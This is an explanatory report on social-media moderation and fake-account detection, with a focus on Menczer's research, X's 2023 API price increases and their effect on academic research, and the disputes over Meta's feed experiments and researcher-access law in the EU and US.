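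### Wrongful removals and who decides

Even a rule that covers only fake accounts will catch real people. Yang and Menczer built a bot detector on top of OpenAI's text classifier, and it did fairly well on the fox8 bots and a matching set of human accounts. But when they tried it on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it labelled 815 as bots. They inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores, and only a few looked suspicious. The classifier wrongly gave high scores to very short tweets, such as "thank you" and "amen".

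A much better detector would still make many mistakes, because real users vastly outnumber fake ones. On a platform with 40 million daily users, a detector that is wrong about only one real user in 1,000 would flag 40,000 real people. Even if it also found all of the roughly 18,000 accounts with AI-generated faces (the higher estimate), more than two thirds of the accounts it flagged would belong to real people.

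This is a strong reason to ask suspicious accounts for proof before removing them, as Menczer suggests in his friction proposals. Looking for groups that act together should also produce fewer errors than judging accounts one by one. But protesters and fans act together too, and Schroeder and colleagues accept that a malicious campaign is hard to tell from a sudden burst of real enthusiasm. They want platforms to disclose when they flag an account and to have a process for correcting mistakes.

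Moderation also gives someone power over who is heard, and many American conservatives believe that platforms have used it against them. Menczer called Musk's concern about this unfounded. Menczer's group had released politically neutral bots on Twitter that each started by following either a liberal or a conservative news source. After a few months, the bots that started with conservative sources had more politically aligned followers, while those that started with liberal sources had drifted towards the centre. Twitter's own researchers found that its ranking favoured conservative politicians in six of seven countries.

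However, both studies looked at what people see and who follows whom. Neither tested whether moderators were quicker to remove conservative posts, which was a large part of the complaint. On that question, Menczer relied on a New York University review that found no reliable evidence of bias, and he conceded that platforms often enforce their rules inconsistently.

Government-ordered moderation raises a bigger worry. Schroeder and colleagues warn that officials could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively, and note that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information. Menczer criticises the Trump administration for dismantling federal programmes against influence campaigns, yet the stronger regulation he wants would require him to trust whichever administration came next with new powers.

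The hardest question is who would judge accuracy. Menczer raised it in 2020, but his 2024 proposal that creators prove their content accurate doesn't answer it. In the Science article, Schroeder and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by having platforms check whether accounts are authentic and independent, not whether their posts are true, although they add that professional fact-checkers have been remarkably accurate and consistent. This position is easier to defend, but a false story would pass if real people were spreading it.

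Checking authenticity puts anonymity at risk, as the stricter forms of friction do, and millions of people online have no identity documents. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously, with cryptography to protect their privacy and periodic checks in case someone has hijacked the account. That would help a dissident only if the verifying organisation could not be forced to reveal the dissident's identity.

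## Researcher access to platform data and X's 2023 restrictions

Much of Menczer's evidence about fake accounts came from Twitter. His group found the fox8 bots in tweets from the last months of free access to the platform's data. Researchers collected those tweets through Twitter's API (application programming interface), which lets outside software request the platform's data.

### What Twitter used to give away

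Twitter opened its first API in 2006. A later version streamed a random 1% of all public tweets as people posted them, and the Academic API let researchers search the full archive, except for tweets no longer on the platform (Bastos, 2025, *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs*). Facebook was larger but much more closed, so Twitter became the platform researchers studied most.

On 2 February 2023 Twitter announced that free access would end a week later, as Hendrix (2023) reported in *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*. After several delays, it published its new prices on 29 March. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics, journalists and civil society researchers, protested in an open letter, which appears in full in Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don't forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023).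 The table combines the letter's figures with the volumes in Techdirt's *It's One API, Michael. What Could It Cost?*

| Access | Price per month | Tweets per month |
|---|---|---|
| Free academic tool (old) | $0 | about 10 million |
| Decahose, a 10% sample (old) | roughly $500 | about 1 billion |
| Basic (new) | $100 | 10,000 |
| Enterprise, cheapest (new) | $42,000 | 50 million |
| Enterprise, middle (new) | $125,000 | 100 million |
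| Enterprise, dearest (new) | $210,000 | 200 million |

The Decahose price is an estimate from the letter, which puts the most expensive new tier at about 400 times the old price. The figure of 10 million comes from *Elon Musk's X restructuring curtails disinformation research, spurs legal fears*, a November 2023 Reuters report in Deccan Herald. Nieman Lab puts the free academic allowance at 100 million, but that probably describes the 1% stream, since a tenth of the Decahose is about 100 million tweets a month.

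The Basic tier is tiny by comparison. It would cover fewer than 19 tweets a month from each of the 535 members of the US Congress. Twitter kept a free version, but users could only post tweets with it, not read them.

### What the change did to research

In September 2023, at Reuters' request, the Coalition surveyed researchers through its members and academic mailing lists. The 167 respondents reported 104 projects that had been cancelled (30), stalled (47) or moved to another platform (27). Another 47 projects were continuing, though some could collect little new data.

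This count includes only what respondents reported. People who had lost a project had more reason to reply, so the survey can't be used to estimate what share of Twitter research stopped. The true number of affected projects is probably higher, because many researchers won't have seen the survey. In April, before the new prices took effect, researchers listed more than 250 projects they expected to be in jeopardy.

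Prices were not the only reason researchers cancelled or paused work. Most respondents blamed the API changes, but 104 of the 167 also worried about legal action. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July, after the group published critical reports about the platform. According to Horizons' *Twitter now demands money from researchers for data access*, some researchers also had to delete data they had already collected, which makes it harder to check their published results.

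The Observatory's Botometer and Hoaxy both depended on the API. Kai-Cheng Yang, who led Botometer's development, told Hendrix in February 2023 that even a very low price would force the team to close its tools or charge people to use them. In December, Josephine Lukito, who helped run the Coalition's survey, called Botometer "effectively defunct" in CJR's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023). She pointed out that Musk had cited the tool when arguing about the number of bots on Twitter.

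Free data alone wouldn't have kept Botometer useful. Menczer wrote in the February 2026 Stuff essay that Botometer could not tell the fox8 bots from human accounts. The Bluesky version can't replace it either, because what it finds on Bluesky may not hold for X.

### Why Menczer wants access required by law

A well-run fake account can pass for a person when viewed on its own. Menczer argues that a network of such accounts is detectable from patterns in when they post, how they move through the social network and how their stories develop.

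Finding those patterns takes a lot of data. Suppose two accounts post the same link within a minute of each other. If each tweet has an independent 1% chance of being in a sample, the chance that the sample contains both posts is 1 in 10,000. At 10%, it is 1 in 100. A researcher who buys 10,000 tweets without knowing which accounts to watch has almost no chance of noticing the match.

Some of the evidence isn't public, as Menczer and four colleagues noted in their part of *Tackling misinformation*, a 2020 collection of short commentaries by Pasquetto, Swire-Thompson and colleagues. Bots and trolls delete old posts and change their identities to avoid detection, so the five wanted platforms to give accredited researchers statistics on deletions, profile changes and the activity of outside apps. They also wanted historical data, because traces of coordination can remain detectable years later.

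The remaining premise is that companies won't reliably provide this data unless they have to. They can profit from fake engagement, and outside research can embarrass them. Twitter shared data generously for more than 16 years without a general legal duty to do so, but then announced the end of free access with a week's notice, which is perhaps the best argument for a law. Its openness also exposed it to more scrutiny than Facebook, so other companies had little reason to follow its example.

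Menczer calls regulation that gives researchers access to platform data "a first step". Data can reveal a network of fake accounts, but a platform or regulator still has to act on it.

### What outsiders learned from neutral bots

The neutral-bot experiment that Menczer cited against Musk in 2022 shows how much outsiders could learn from the old API and where they ran into limits. For *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2020) ran 15 bots on Twitter from 10 July to 1 December 2019. Three bots started from each of five news sources: The Nation on the left, The Washington Post, USA Today, The Wall Street Journal, and Breitbart News on the right. Each bot also followed ten random accounts that either followed its news source or were followed by it.

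After that, all the bots used the same rules. They liked, shared, replied and followed at random, 20 to 30 times a day, and could not understand the content. Any political difference between them had to come from where they started and what they encountered on Twitter, not from their own preferences.

The left-wing bots drifted towards the centre, while the right-wing bots stayed on the right, gained followers faster and ended up in denser networks. Almost 15% of the links in the right-wing bots' feeds led to low-credibility sources, the highest share of any group, even though the researchers didn't count Breitbart as a low-credibility source.

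Each group had only three bots, so one chance event could strongly affect its results. One centre-right bot, for example, moved left after it happened to follow CNN. Each political position also had only one starting source, so some of the effect of starting on the right may be due to Breitbart in particular. Chen and colleagues deliberately used few bots because a large group might have spread misinformation to real people.

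The researchers also checked the feed itself for bias by comparing the political slant of the 50 latest tweets in each bot's feed with that of 500 tweets from the accounts it followed. If Twitter had been hiding conservative posts, the feed would have leaned further left than those accounts. The two mostly matched. The clearest gaps were in the right-wing bots' feeds, which were closer to the centre than the accounts they followed when the researchers judged slant by hashtags, and in the centrist bots' feeds, which were further left when they judged it by links. Both gaps were small at most on the other measure.

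This test couldn't show whether Twitter's ranking pushed conservative posts up or down, because the API did not supply the ranked feed that users saw. Twitter's own staff could test the ranking, and they found that it mostly favoured the right.

In his 2022 essay, Menczer wrote that the experiment gave evidence of "a conservative, rather than a liberal bias" at Twitter, which is more than the experiment supports. Chen and colleagues found a drift to the right, but they thought the way people used the platform could explain it, and they found no strong or consistent bias in the feed.

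### What insiders missed about Facebook's feed

Working with a company lets researchers avoid the ranking problem, but it can create another. Guess and colleagues ran an experiment with Meta, Facebook's owner, from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and published it in *Science* in 2023. Some Facebook users got a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual algorithm. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The researchers concluded that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of trends such as growing polarisation.

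However, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment to limit false claims about election fraud, and Guess and colleagues didn't report them. Bagchi, Menczer and four colleagues raised the problem in a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, they found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. They argued that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the original result.

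The period of lower exposure covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the algorithmic feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 40.9% less. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of the drop, in which case the changes reduced untrustworthy content by more than 24%.

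Guess and colleagues replied that their results compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their overall conclusions stood. They had already written that a different ranking system might have produced different results. According to the Courthouse News article *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had publicly announced the changes but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

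Meta didn't keep the changes to its algorithm secret, but readers of the original paper could not have known about them. Platforms don't have to register such changes in advance, as researchers often do with their plans for an experiment. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to look better. They don't claim that Meta did so, and an election is reason enough for emergency measures.

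The same issue affects a newer study from the 2020 project, which Marian-Andrei Rizoiu discusses in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The study had nearly 16,000 volunteers. For three months, researchers removed posts from half the volunteers' feeds if the sources had repeatedly shared falsehoods. Those volunteers saw about 70% less of this content, yet none of the ten outcomes, including belief in false claims, changed measurably on either Facebook or Instagram.

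That is evidence against large, quick effects on what people believe, and researchers could not have produced it without a platform's help. But the emergency measures had already reduced misinformation in everyone's feed, so the experiment tested a small further reduction. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, but the project's independent evaluator had earlier called the arrangement "independence by permission".

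Even the critics needed Meta's permission, since Bagchi and colleagues used a dataset that Meta shared under an agreement. By the time of their letter, Meta had not updated the dataset since 2022.

### Privacy, cost and abuse

Platforms have a serious reason to be careful with data. In 2018, the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to share it. An academic had collected the data through an app that used Facebook's API. After this became public, platforms tightened access for everyone.

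Menczer and his co-authors answered in 2020 that platforms should limit access to accredited researchers, respect users' privacy settings and follow ethical and legal rules. That deals with much of the problem, but people often delete posts because they no longer want anyone to see them. Platforms could fairly safely share statistics on deletions, but not the deleted posts. Asking users to donate their own data would avoid the problem of consent and could show what real people see, but it would miss bot networks because their operators won't volunteer.

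*Twitter Data Access Update* (2023), a message to a mailing list for internet researchers, argued that access was never really free, because shareholders, lenders and advertisers paid for the engineers, buildings and bandwidth. A former employee told Reuters that Twitter ended free academic access because it urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs.

This is a fair argument for charging researchers what the service costs, but it doesn't explain the new prices. The most expensive tier costs 400 times as much as the Decahose for a fifth of the tweets, or about 2,000 times as much per tweet. Even if the old price was well below cost, the new one seems to be set for large companies. AI developers also want a steady supply of posts for training, so X has a valuable product to protect. A law that covered only non-commercial research would still let X sell data to AI developers.

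Musk instead blamed abuse of the free API by "bot scammers and opinion manipulators" and suggested charging about $100 a month with identity checks, according to TechRadar's *Twitter API no longer free as platform will begin charging, angering developers*. His proposal sounds much like Menczer's argument for friction. In 2020, Menczer and Hills had suggested a small fee for receiving information.

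But the fee was poorly targeted, because bot operators could still post through the free version of the API, while researchers now had to pay to read data. Yang also told Hendrix that many commercial bot makers already avoided the API by controlling Twitter's own app through simulated Android phones.

Data and detection tools can help manipulators too. Menczer and his co-authors wrote in 2020 that all platforms with APIs "are vulnerable — and exploited". In one of Menczer's own studies, Chen and colleagues made their neutral bots behave more like people by adjusting the timing of the bots' actions until Botometer gave them the lowest score. A hostile operator could have done the same. Restricting access to accredited researchers would reduce this risk, but it might also rule out public tools like Botometer, which journalists and ordinary users relied on.

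### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union has come closest to the researcher access Menczer wants. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, which covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, lets qualifying researchers get public data, such as posts and their engagement counts. Vetted researchers can also request internal data through a national regulator, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025.

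To be vetted, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets. These rules address most of the privacy and abuse objections, but the process is slower than opening an API.

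Vetted access could have helped in both cases above, because researchers could request data on how Twitter ranked posts or records of when Facebook changed its algorithm. But the research has to concern risks in the EU, so a study purely of American elections might not qualify. Article 40 also doesn't give researchers the power to run experiments on a platform.

X has been the main test of enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported that the Commission accepted X's corrective plan in July 2026. X has six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026), so the deadline falls in January 2027. X is also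 challenging the fine, and the US government has said it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

In 2022, members of the US Congress proposed similar rights for researchers in the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act and the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues cited the second as a law that could allow independent audits if properly enforced. Menczer was still asking for regulation of this kind in February 2026.

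### Cuts to research funding

Researchers who have a right to data still need money to analyse it. In the 2026 essay, Menczer criticised the Trump administration for defunding research on influence campaigns.

The administration presents the cuts as a defence of free speech. In an executive order of January 2025, it accused the previous government of censoring Americans under the guise of fighting misinformation. That April the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university research, said it would no longer fund research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe protected speech, and it began cancelling grants.

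Critics have some reason for concern, since Menczer uses his research to argue for stronger moderation. But studying manipulation is different from deciding what to remove, and the same data can expose unfair moderation. To find out whether moderators treat conservatives more harshly, researchers would need funding and records of what platforms removed and why.
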